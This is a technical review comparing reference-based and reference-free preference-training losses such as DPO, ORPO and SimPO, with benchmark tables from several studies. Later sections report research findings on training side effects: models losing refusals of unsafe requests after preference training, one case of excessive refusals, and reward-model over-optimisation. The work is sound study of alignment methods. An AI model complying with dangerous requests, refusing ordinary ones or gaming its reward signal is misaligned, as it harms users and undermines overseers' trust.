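| Starting model | Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SFT only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Base | Merged ORPO loss | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| After SFT | Merged ORPO loss | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| After SFT | ORPO's preference term alone | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| After SFT | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Merging the stages more than doubles the win rate of SFT alone. But separating them raises ORPO's win rate by another nine points, to within the margin of error of DPO's.

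A separate SFT stage isn't enough by itself. Starting from the same SFT model, training scored 13.4% with the SFT term in the loss and 24.1% without it. This is probably because the SFT term keeps training the policy to imitate the chosen responses, and a model that only imitates them scores 6.7%. The preference term weakens as the policy learns to order the pairs, while the SFT term stays as strong.

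A single stage also has to use one learning rate for both fine-tuning and preference learning. Gorbatovski and colleagues used 6 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT, but the preference term worked best at 5 × 10⁻⁷, twelve times lower. A rate high enough to teach a base model to answer questions with the merged loss may be too high for learning preferences. However, the best λ was 1.0, the highest value they tried, so a larger λ might have narrowed the difference.

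Other experiments also found that an SFT term can hurt a model that has already had SFT. When Zhao and colleagues added one to length-normalised DPO, the win rate fell from 44.3% to 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but by only one point with Llama-3-70B as the judge. In the same study, the full ORPO loss left Llama-3-8B Instruct's win rate unchanged at 22.9%, and adding an SFT term to SimPO caused an even larger drop than adding one to DPO. The term helped in translation, perhaps because more than half of the chosen translations came from GPT-4 or a person and so gave ALMA better examples to learn from than its own output.

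These results affect how to read published ORPO scores. Meng and colleagues, for example, used an ORPO loss that includes the SFT term on models that had already had SFT, which is the weakest ORPO arrangement in Gorbatovski and colleagues' table.

### Does the preference term already contain SFT?

Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected that the SFT term was redundant because of the algebra. With p_w and p_l for the two geometric means, the penalty expands to

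−log p_w − log(1 − p_l) + log( p_w(1 − p_l) + p_l(1 − p_w) )

The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen response, and the second penalises the model for giving the rejected response a high probability. For the example pair, the three terms are 2.00, 0.28 and −1.15, which add up to the 1.13 calculated earlier.

But the third term also contains p_w, and it cancels much of the first. Suppose both responses in the example become ten times less probable per token. The SFT loss correctly rises from 2.0 to 4.3, but the penalty falls slightly, from 1.13 to 1.04. So although the preference term contains the SFT loss algebraically, it doesn't keep the chosen response probable in the same way. The experiment is better evidence than the algebra that the separate SFT term is unnecessary, but it shows this only for a model that has already had SFT and trains at a low learning rate.

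### ORPO with a β

Gorbatovski and colleagues also added the setting that ORPO had left out:

preference term = −log σ( β · log( odds(y_w) / odds(y_l) ) )

The original ORPO corresponds to β = 1. λ is a separate parameter that multiplies the whole penalty, although some training code calls it "beta". When the chosen response has ten times the odds of the rejected one, a pair's weight is 0.09 at β = 1, 0.24 at β = 0.5 and 0.39 at β = 0.2. As in DPO, a smaller β lets well-separated pairs keep affecting training for longer.

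Tuning β raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.46 points. It raised the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on summarising Reddit posts by 7.0 points. The best β was between 0.2 and 0.7 for chat and summarisation. For mathematics, it was 0.001 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.005 with the 14-billion-parameter version. The original value of 1 was not the best in any of the six settings.

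ORPO doesn't have less to tune than DPO. Hong and colleagues write that it needs no special hyperparameter, yet they set λ to 0.25 for Phi-2, 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.1 for Mistral. Moving the SFT term into a separate stage makes λ almost irrelevant, because it then only rescales the loss and Adam cancels the rescaling. But β then needs tuning instead, as do the learning rate and length of the SFT stage. This two-stage version has the same settings as DPO, and its remaining practical advantage is that it needs no reference model.

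### When a single stage still makes sense

Training in a single stage saves less computation than it seems to. If a forward pass on a pair again counts as one unit, an epoch of SFT on the chosen responses takes about 1.5 units per pair. Adding an epoch of ORPO's preference term brings the total to 4.5, while adding an epoch of DPO instead brings it to 5.5. The merged loss takes only three units per epoch, but it did best with two epochs, which take six.

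The SFT stage can also be small. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT on different fractions of UltraChat, a dataset of about 208,000 conversations, before preference training. With 10% of the data, the methods they tested reached at least 95% of their scores with the full dataset. Below 5%, DPO and IPO did better than ORPO and SimPO, so a reference model seems to help most when the SFT stage is very short.

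The merged loss remains a reasonable choice for a developer who has a base model and preference pairs and wants a single, simple training run. It requires roughly twice as much computation per epoch as SFT on the chosen responses, because the model also processes the rejected ones. For a model that has already had SFT, including most released chat models, the evidence favours leaving the SFT term out.

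## Do reference-free methods win when every method is tuned equally?

When researchers tune both kinds of method with similar care, the best models trained without a reference model score about as well as the best ones trained with one. Earlier papers often reported clearer wins for reference-free methods. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Human Alignment with \*PO*, the first version of their study, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe a common reason: papers compare the best run from a search over the new method's settings with a baseline run at fixed default settings.

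### How an unequal search misleads

ORPO's Mistral-7B model has a length-controlled win rate of 14.7% on AlpacaEval 2. In Liu and colleagues' sweep, DPO on Mistral-7B scored 14.03% at the usual β of 0.1 and 16.25% at 0.01, so ORPO beats DPO when β is 0.1 and loses when it is 0.01. These results don't establish which method is better, because the models had different training data and the differences are small enough to be noise, but they do show that the baseline's β can determine which method scores higher.

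No single default β would make DPO a fair baseline everywhere. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched for the best β in six combinations of model and task. For chat, it was 0.003 with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.005 with Mistral 7B and 0.01 with Llama 3.2 3B. For summarisation, it was 0.05. For mathematics, it was 0.05 with a 14-billion-parameter model and 0.1 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Fixing β at 0.1 would have given DPO its best value in one of the six cases.

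Running each method at its default settings doesn't ensure a fair comparison. In Xu and colleagues' 2026 study of margins, for example, SimPO ranked more pairs correctly than DPO, but the study tested DPO only at β = 0.1, which is probably too high for DPO to do its best on that measure.

A longer search can also raise a method's best score by luck. If runs of equal quality vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 12 will be about 1.6 points above the average, and the best of 48 about 2.2 points. Meng and colleagues tried 12 settings for DPO and 48 for SimPO, so on this assumption the extra runs gave SimPO an advantage of about 0.6 points. SimPO led by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, so this advantage explains only a small part of its lead. Luck matters more when the baseline gets a single run.

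### Eight losses on one grid

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight methods using the same pipeline. For each model and task, every method started from the same SFT model and trained on the same pairs, with at least six values of β and, in most cases, three or four learning rates. They used the two-stage form of ORPO, which drops the SFT term and adds a β. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

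The methods differ both in whether they use a reference and in whether their loss is pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. A pointwise loss has separate terms for raising the chosen response's score and lowering the rejected one's, so the level of each score matters too. ASFT, for example, is a pointwise counterpart of ORPO, and neither uses a reference. Cal-DPO also contains a pairwise term, but Gorbatovski and colleagues count it as pointwise.

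The table gives each method's best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for two Llama models trained on UltraFeedback. It also gives the mean of the method's three best settings and its Arena-Hard win rate. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Reference | Loss | 3B, best | 8B, best | 8B, mean of top three | 8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 |
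| IPO | yes | pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | no | pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | no | pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | yes | pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 17.3 |
| NCA | yes | pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | yes | pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | no | pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 13.5 |

Among the pairwise methods, using a reference makes almost no difference to the best result. At 8 billion parameters, the two methods with a reference average 27.5% and the two without one average 28.0%, and each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points. At 3 billion parameters, the averages are 11.3% and 10.6%. SimPO and ORPO are about two points ahead on Arena-Hard, but each of those scores has a margin of error of roughly two points, and the test doesn't correct for length.

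The search wasn't perfectly equal. On the 8-billion-parameter model, SimPO had seven runs, at a single learning rate and a fixed γ/β of 0.5, while DPO had 18. SimPO still matched DPO, even though the imbalance favoured DPO, the reverse of the usual bias. DPO's best learning rate was the highest on the grid, so it may not have reached its peak either.

On an easier task, summarising Reddit posts, the methods scored almost the same. GPT-4o chose DPO's summary over the dataset's in 91.2% of comparisons, SimPO's in 91.6% and ORPO's in 90.2%. With Mistral 7B, the ranking depended on the test. IPO had the highest length-controlled win rate (24.5%), and SimPO had the highest Arena-Hard score (22.3%).

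Mathematics has checkable answers, so no judge model is involved. These are average scores over six test sets, in per cent:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| ORPO | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| SimPO | 28.9 | 31.5 |

ORPO matches DPO on the larger model, so the lack of a reference can't by itself explain why SimPO is 1.3 points behind DPO. About 0.9 of those points come from one test set, MinervaMath, on which SimPO scored 18.2% and DPO 23.7%. SimPO's best β for both models was 20, the highest value tried, so a larger β might have narrowed the gap.

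### Why pairwise losses did better

Whether the loss was pairwise mattered far more than whether it used a reference model. At 8 billion parameters, the pairwise methods beat the pointwise ones by 5.1 points on average. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this difference by comparing it with the differences from all 70 ways of dividing the eight methods into two groups of four. No other division favoured the first group by as much, so the p-value was 1/70, or 0.014. At 3 billion parameters, the difference was half a point, with a p-value of 0.057.

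Their explanation starts from what happens when both scores for a prompt rise by the same amount. Suppose β = 1, the chosen response has a score of 0.5 and the rejected one has a score of −0.5. A pairwise logistic loss raises the first and lowers the second with gradients of equal size, σ(−1) or 0.27. ASFT's gradients are also equal in size, at 0.38. If both scores rise by 2.5, to 3 and 2, the pairwise gradients stay the same. ASFT's gradient shrinks to 0.05 on the chosen score and grows to 0.88 on the rejected one, so it mostly pushes the average down.

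A pointwise loss therefore trains the model to correct the general level of its scores for each prompt, even when it already ranks the responses correctly. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this uses up capacity that the model could use on harder pairs. If so, the harm should be greatest on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has enough capacity on easy tasks to correct both the score level and the ranking, and too little on very hard tasks to correct either.

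Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the idea with tiny neural networks of one to eight hidden units, averaging over 1,000 random seeds. When some prompts had higher scores than others, pairwise losses did better in networks of intermediate size, but the two types of loss performed similarly in networks with more than four units. This supports the mechanism in a setting much simpler than a language model. They leave open whether removing such differences between prompts is ever useful in itself.

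They also conclude that the type of score is secondary, which holds for DPO's ratio to the reference and ORPO's odds but not for every score they tried. One alternative, taken from a version of DPO with a different divergence, scores a response by −β·π_ref/π_θ. On the 14-billion-parameter mathematics model, its pairwise form reached 28.4% and its pointwise form 27.5%. Both are well below DPO's 32.8% and below the 30.8% to 31.0% of the four pointwise methods in the main comparison. A poor choice of score can lower performance more than a pointwise loss does.

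These results suggest grouping SimPO with DPO rather than with every other reference-free method. SimPER has no reference either, but its loss is a sum of separate terms for the two responses, which makes it pointwise. Gorbatovski and colleagues didn't include it.

### When the settings are not the best ones

A developer who can do only a few runs may care more about a method's typical result than its best one. Ahrabian and colleagues designed their study around this. They trained Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF, a set of preference pairs about safety and helpfulness, and tested it on prompts from HH-RLHF. A separate 1.4-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses.

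At their best settings, the methods scored similarly. LN-DPO's mean score was 0.3% higher than DPO's, and SimPO's was 2.7% higher. In the first version of the study, Ahrabian and colleagues nevertheless described DPO's responses as long and inferior, and recommended SimPO as the best starting point. In the published version, they conclude that the three methods perform similarly at their best settings and differ mainly at other settings.

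To measure that difference, they compared each method's best model and then a model from its upper quartile, meaning one that beat 75% of the method's other settings. The table shows the percentage of responses on which each method won, with ties making up the rest:

| Comparison | Best models | Upper-quartile models |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO against DPO | 51.1 to 47.5 | 54.3 to 44.3 |
| LN-DPO against DPO | 49.5 to 49.0 | 51.8 to 45.7 |
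| SimPO against LN-DPO | 51.1 to 46.4 | 50.1 to 47.3 |

When the best model from each method is compared, SimPO leads DPO by 3.6 points and LN-DPO is level with DPO. When the upper-quartile models are compared, SimPO's lead over DPO grows to 10 points and LN-DPO leads DPO by 6. DPO's score therefore drops more than the other two when the settings are good but not ideal.

Gorbatovski and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about stability. They plotted chat performance against the ratio of the learning rate to β and found that methods with a reference were generally more stable and less prone to losing quality than those without one. The reference did not affect the best score a method could reach.

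Ahrabian and colleagues varied SimPO's β only from 1 to 2.5, a far narrower range in relative terms than they used for DPO, while Gorbatovski and colleagues varied it from 0.05 to 5. The wider range includes values low enough that the loss hardly flattens as the gap between responses grows. SimPO looks fragile only when its settings are far from the recommended ones.

Poor settings also cause different problems for the two methods. If β is too high, DPO stays close to the SFT model and learns little. SimPO has no reference term to limit how far it moves from the SFT model, so a learning rate that is too high or a β that is too low can damage the model. SimPO is therefore a good choice for a developer who starts from published settings on a similar model. On an unfamiliar model or dataset, DPO with a moderate β is less likely to cause damage.

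Ahrabian and colleagues' recommendations also show how much published settings can vary. For SimPO, they suggest β between 1.0 and 1.5 and γ near 1.2, which requires a per-token gap of 0.8 to 1.2. That gap is at or above the top of the range that Meng and colleagues used for their own models. Ahrabian and colleagues attribute the lower β to a difference in response length between the two training sets.

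### Is it the missing reference or the length normalisation?

SimPO changes DPO by normalising by response length, dropping the reference model and adding a target margin, so comparing the two methods doesn't show which change matters. LN-DPO makes only the first change, so including it in the comparison can separate the effect of length normalisation from that of the other two.

In Ahrabian and colleagues' study, length normalisation accounts for most of SimPO's gains over DPO in robustness and brevity. At the upper quartile, LN-DPO leads DPO by 6 points, and SimPO leads LN-DPO by less than 3. LN-DPO's best model wrote responses 16% shorter than DPO's, and SimPO's wrote responses 23% shorter. SimPO's best score was only slightly higher than DPO's, and almost all of that gain came from the change from LN-DPO to SimPO.

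In Meng and colleagues' ablation, DPO with length normalisation nearly matched SimPO on the base model but fell far behind it on the Instruct model. On both models, the reference-free loss without length normalisation did worse than DPO, so any benefit from dropping the reference depends on length normalisation.

Ahrabian and colleagues argue that LN-DPO could benefit from taking each pair's required gap from the reference model, whereas SimPO uses a constant. The required gap is larger for pairs that the reference already separates in the right order, so training puts more weight on them and less on pairs that the reference scores closely or ranks the other way, where wrong labels are more likely. The researchers therefore expect LN-DPO to overfit less and be less sensitive to wrong labels, but they didn't test this by flipping labels.

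Zhao and colleagues' *RainbowPO* treats the reference as a matter of degree. It sorts various methods' changes to DPO into seven kinds, tests them on Llama-3-8B Instruct, and combines the useful ones, including length normalisation, in a single loss. Training with length normalisation and the ordinary reference raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 44.3%.

RainbowPO then mixes the two ways of setting the required gap:

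required gap = α · (reference model's per-token gap) + (1 − α) · (a constant)

Setting α = 1 gives LN-DPO, and α = 0 gives SimPO. For the example pair, the reference's per-token gap is −0.67. With a constant of 0.5, an equal mixture requires a gap of about −0.08. The policy's gap of −0.6 falls short of that by 0.5, compared with 1.1 under SimPO.

The complete combination reached 51.7%, but it includes other changes, such as a different way of sampling the training pairs, so the mixture isn't responsible for the whole gain. Still, RainbowPO's best loss keeps part of the reference, which counts against the idea that the reference only holds training back.

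### SimPO comes last at one size and first at another

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran about 240 training runs with identical code for every method. The models were Qwen2.5 Instruct models of four sizes, and most of the tests used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the training problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved:

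| Model size | Before training | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 26.1 |
| 1.5B | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 38.7 |
| 3B | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 6.9 |
| 7B, with LoRA | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 85.8 |

Among the methods that learn from fixed data, SimPO performs worst at 1.5 billion parameters and best at 7 billion. Li concludes that results on small models don't predict the ranking on larger ones. In a second experiment, Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with 20 preference losses, running each loss five times. None was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

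SimPO's settings undermine much of this. Li writes that the 20 losses used each method's published defaults, but the paper lists a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5 for SimPO. These settings require a per-token gap, γ/β, of 5 nats (units of natural logarithm), so the typical chosen token must be about 148 times as probable as the typical rejected one. Meng and colleagues used gaps between 0.12 and 0.80 nats for their own models. The listed settings are for the main comparison, but SimPO scored 38.7% there and 38.2% in the 20-way test, so both probably used the same settings.

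A β of 0.1 is normal for DPO but far below SimPO's usual range, so a pair's weight in the update barely changes with its gap:

| Policy's per-token gap | Weight at β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 | Weight at β = 2, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.05 |

With Li's settings, pairs that the policy already separates well affect its updates almost as strongly as pairs that it ranks wrongly. SimPO's last place at 1.5 billion parameters is therefore evidence about this configuration, but only weak evidence of how SimPO performs at its recommended settings.

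SimPO's win at 7 billion parameters is also uncertain. Li found that a bug in how the code passed on random seeds had made repeated runs identical. After fixing it, Li retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter models, and SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. Li reports no new runs at 7 billion parameters, so SimPO's two-point lead over DPO there is based on effectively one run of each method. At the smaller size, a single run had put SimPO's score almost five points too high.

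That lead also depends on how answers are scored. The scores in the table count only answers in a particular format. Under a more flexible rule, the order reverses at 7 billion parameters, with DPO solving 85.0% of the problems and SimPO 81.0%. Li attributes SimPO's higher strict score to excellent formatting, but formatting alone can't explain why SimPO does worse under the flexible rule, since a correct, well-formatted answer should satisfy both. The model may have kept writing after its answer, causing the flexible rule to pick up a later number.

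Li's larger models used LoRA, so either size or LoRA could have caused the reversal. SimPO scored 6.9% at 3 billion parameters both with LoRA and with full training, which suggests that LoRA wasn't responsible. But Li could not run full training at 7 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of LoRA at that size.

The wrong settings for SimPO don't affect the comparison between DPO and the other losses with a reference. None of those losses was significantly better than DPO, but the test could detect only large differences. DPO's five runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so after Li's correction for 19 comparisons, an equally variable method would have needed a lead of about six points to count as significantly better. ORPO, which has no reference, led DPO by 4.1 points, which wasn't enough to be significant. Twelve of the 20 losses also ended with exactly the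 same loss value in all five runs, so it isn't clear how independent the runs were.

ORPO's first place may owe more to its SFT term than to the lack of a reference model. It scored 53.9%, close to the 54.4% from SFT on correct solutions. The other reference-free losses ranked far apart, with CPO sixth, AlphaPO nineteenth and SimPO last, which doesn't suggest that removing the reference has a consistent effect.

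Li's estimate that the choice of loss changes scores by only about one point is therefore too precise for the data. The results better support the finding that differences between methods depend on the task. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods' scores on GSM8K spanned 19.3 points. On MATH, a harder set of problems that the models had not trained on, the same five were within 0.54 points of each other, and SimPO came second.

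### The largest benchmark leaves the question open

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. Each algorithm got the same search, with three values for each of three hyperparameters. The model was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, and the tasks were summarisation and helpful, harmless dialogue.

DPO was among the strongest methods. A 7-billion-parameter judge preferred its output to the SFT model's in 69% of comparisons on both summarisation and dialogue. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, won 75% on summarisation and 68% on dialogue. IPO matched DPO on summarisation but won only 51% on dialogue. Each figure comes from 200 prompts, which gives a standard error of about three points. Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at 70%.

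This search is fair in that it gave each algorithm an equal budget, but it doesn't include SimPO, ORPO or CPO. Its version of DPO also collects new preferences during training, unlike the version in the other comparisons. And every algorithm had a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3, so none was entirely reference-free.

Spangher and colleagues found that the best runs in the benchmark tended to use small learning rates. They suggest limiting either the size of the updates or the distance from the SFT model, since doing both may hold training back too much. They conclude that the best runs needed little KL regularisation, but DPO did best with the strongest penalty in two of three tests.

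The DPO settings listed include β = 0, which was best in the same number of tests. Ordinary DPO can't learn at β = 0, so β must do something else in these tests, and its values can't be assumed to carry over to the usual loss.

### What open developers have chosen

The open-model reports *Tulu 3*, *Olmo 3*, *Apertus 1.5* and *Jais 2* all describe training with a reference, by DPO or LN-DPO.

These choices are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. *Tulu 3* and *Olmo 3* both come from the Allen Institute for AI, so *Olmo 3* may have carried over a recipe that worked. *Tulu 3* tested SimPO before choosing LN-DPO, but gave only LN-DPO further tuning. The Chatbot Arena result of Gemma-2-9B favours SimPO, but SimPO's own developers trained that model.

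These teams have little reason to switch to a reference-free method to save memory or tuning effort. They can cache the reference model's outputs instead of keeping the model in memory, and LN-DPO has one fewer hyperparameter to tune than SimPO.

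## What happens to a model's other abilities when the reference is removed?

Preference training can make a model worse at mathematics and less likely to refuse dangerous requests. DPO has these effects too, because its reference model doesn't stop the chosen responses from becoming less likely. In the tests so far, the learning rate and an SFT term affected mathematical ability more than the reference did.

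### How the loss can fall while both responses become less likely

The DPO and SimPO losses depend only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. In the example pair, SimPO's loss at β = 2 and γ = 1 starts at 2.31. Two very different changes to the policy would bring it down to 0.31:

| | Chosen, mean log-probability | Rejected, mean log-probability | SimPO loss | Typical probability of a chosen token |
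|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.0 | −1.4 | 2.31 | 13.5% |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0.31 | 36.8% |
| Both fall | −3.0 | −4.0 | 0.31 | 5.0% |

In the last row, the 20-token chosen response has become about 500 million times less likely as a whole.

DPO's loss also stays the same when the log-probabilities of both responses fall by the same amount. Log-probabilities of −60 and −62 give the same margin Δ as −40 and −42, because the reference gap is constant. The DPO derivation avoids this problem by considering every possible response. If the data compared all responses to a prompt, the differences would determine the ratio π_θ/π_ref up to one constant, and the constant would follow because probabilities add up to one. Most datasets compare only two responses per prompt, which leaves the rest of the distribution unconstrained.

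In DPO, the reference changes only the weight of each preference pair, which sets the size of the update but not its direction. The weight falls as the policy's log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses rises above the reference's gap, and this limits drift indirectly. SimPO's loss doesn't depend on where the model started, which helps to explain why SimPO drifted much further than DPO in Xu and colleagues' comparison.

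### Why DPO also lowers the chosen response

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. The paper calls this benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

To find the cause, they reduced training to a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When they used DPO to train OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while the probabilities of "No" and "Never" rose. These figures are averages over ten runs with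 different prompts.

This happens because a model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of a vector for the text so far and a vector for that token. Suppose, to simplify, that each vector is a single number, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training can widen the lead of "No" over "Never" by increasing the text's number. An increase of 1 changes the three scores by −2, −1 and +1, so "No" gains 1 on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" also gains 2 on "No".

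For longer responses, Razin and colleagues found that displacement is worst when the model represents the two responses similarly. They add up the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each response, giving h_w for the chosen response and h_l for the rejected one, and compute

similarity score = h_w · h_l − h_w · h_w

Pairs with high scores contributed most to the displacement. The analysis covers any loss that depends on the difference in log-probabilities, with or without a reference. IPO produced the same effect as DPO in the one-token tests.

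### Mathematics and truthfulness

Meng and colleagues tested their trained models on six standard benchmarks. The largest changes were on GSM8K, where the scores were as follows, in per cent:

| Model | SFT or Instruct model | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 42.2 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 50.0 |
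| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 64.6 |

On average, DPO lost 8 points and SimPO lost 11. SimPO scored well below DPO on two of the models and slightly above it on the other two. ORPO has no reference either, yet its average rose by 2.5 points, so the missing reference can't be the main cause of the losses. Meng and colleagues credit ORPO's SFT term for its better result.

Meng and colleagues suggest that preference training may fail to make correct solutions more likely, and note that changing one token can make a correct solution wrong, as when 2 + 2 = 4 becomes 2 + 2 = 5. Razin and colleagues' analysis predicts the most displacement for nearly identical pairs like these. Meng and colleagues also list the training data, the hyperparameters and mismatched chat templates as possible causes.

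Other abilities declined less or improved. Neither DPO nor SimPO lowered any model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than 1.7 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, SimPO raised all four models' scores by 1.6 to 14.1 points. Meng and colleagues see this as a promising sign for safety training, but they acknowledge that SimPO's objective doesn't explicitly address safety or honesty and that UltraFeedback mainly concerns helpfulness.

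### Refusals

Displacement can make a model less likely to refuse unsafe requests, even when the training is meant to make it refuse more. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs whose chosen responses refused unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a set of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the chosen refusals to responses that complied. Removing the pairs with the highest similarity scores prevented the drop more effectively than adding an SFT term.

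Training on ordinary chat preferences can also weaken refusals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two versions of a model, one of which saw more safety-related text in the last part of pretraining. After DPO on Chatbot Arena preferences, the refusal rate across three safety benchmarks fell by 9.1 percentage points for the ordinary version and by 6.8 for the version with more safety text, averaged over three seeds.

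The choice of refusals also matters. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the chosen responses were at first refusals written by people. The model assigned this text low probability, and DPO made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. Refusals that the model generated itself, prompted by a system message, taught it to refuse unsafe requests without these side effects. A chosen response can therefore be too similar to the rejected one or too unlike what the model would write.

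All three studies trained with a reference. They show that a reference doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its refusals, but they can't show whether SimPO or ORPO would do more damage.

### Confident wrong answers

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, studied confident wrong answers, defined as those to which a model gives a geometric mean token probability of at least 95%. They put 22,267 factual questions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models. The tuned versions gave between 10 and 35 times as many confident wrong answers as the base versions. For Mistral-7B, the number rose from 97 to 1,366. The tuned versions had also been through other kinds of post-training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

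Huang and colleagues also ran DPO themselves, starting from Mistral-7B Instruct, which made 1,615 confident errors before the training. One epoch raised the number of confident errors by only about 1%, but after eight epochs it had reached 2,409. After ten epochs, accuracy had fallen from 47.8% to 42.9%. When they capped DPO's margin, with a lower cap where the reference was less certain, the model made 1,480 confident errors after ten epochs and its accuracy was 47.6%. These results are good evidence against training for many epochs, but most DPO recipes use between one and three.

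Their evidence on SimPO is a single one-epoch run on 3,000 pairs. In the table, the first-token margin is the difference between the raw scores of the two most likely first tokens:

| Training | Confident errors | Accuracy (%) | First-token margin | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,615 | 47.8 | 3.61 | 0.91 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 1,641 | 47.1 | 3.92 | 0.80 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 1,701 | 46.8 | 4.07 | 0.74 |
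| SimPO, γ = 1 | 1,687 | 45.4 | 3.80 | 0.99 |

SimPO has the lowest accuracy, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the reference has a stabilising role. But DPO with β = 0.05 made more confident errors than SimPO, so halving β mattered at least as much as dropping the reference. The listed learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, is also ten times the rate Meng and colleagues chose for SimPO on a Mistral Instruct model.

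Huang and colleagues derive the claim that SimPO pushes confidence up without limit, but they do not measure it. Their derivation shows that a training pair's gradient never reaches zero at a finite gap, which is also true of DPO. Extending this result to questions about facts outside the training data requires further assumptions. The measurements don't fit the claim well, since SimPO increased the first-token margin less than DPO did and made the first token less certain on average.

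### When the policy generates its own training data

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. SimPO's loss comes from the same objective, apart from length normalisation and the target margin, which are practical additions.

In one experiment, researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The policy wrote summaries during training, and a separate reward model scored them. Some runs subtracted the usual KL penalty from the score. Others added the length-normalised bonus −(β/|y|) · log π_θ(y|x), which needs no reference model. GPT-4o-mini then compared the final models' summaries with those in the dataset.

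Training was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with the KL penalty. With the entropy bonus, all three models over-optimised at that rate, meaning they raised the reward model's score at the expense of real quality. The smallest and largest models trained stably at 10⁻⁷, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still over-optimised at 10⁻⁷ and at 5 × 10⁻⁸, with every bonus tried, and never beat its SFT starting point. The bonus didn't explain the stable runs, because the smallest model did about as well without it.

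Under a well-tuned KL penalty, divergence from the starting model rose at first and then grew slowly, whereas with the entropy bonus it rose roughly in a straight line for the smallest and largest models. The middle model over-optimised at similar levels of divergence, so no single KL value marks the point where quality suffers. The change from one policy to the next also kept growing, and much tighter limits on the size of each update didn't prevent this in the middle model.

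The entropy bonus doesn't pull a policy back towards the starting model. Suppose the policy starts to write odd text that has a mean log-probability of −1 per token under the policy and −5 under the starting model. The KL penalty subtracts an average of 4β per token. The entropy bonus adds an average of β per token, as it would for ordinary text with the same probability under the policy.

Reversing the sign of the bonus, so that it rewarded low entropy, prevented over-optimisation in the smallest model at 10⁻⁶ but not in the middle one. The entropy term therefore contributes to over-optimisation but is not its only cause. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration once and tested only summarisation.

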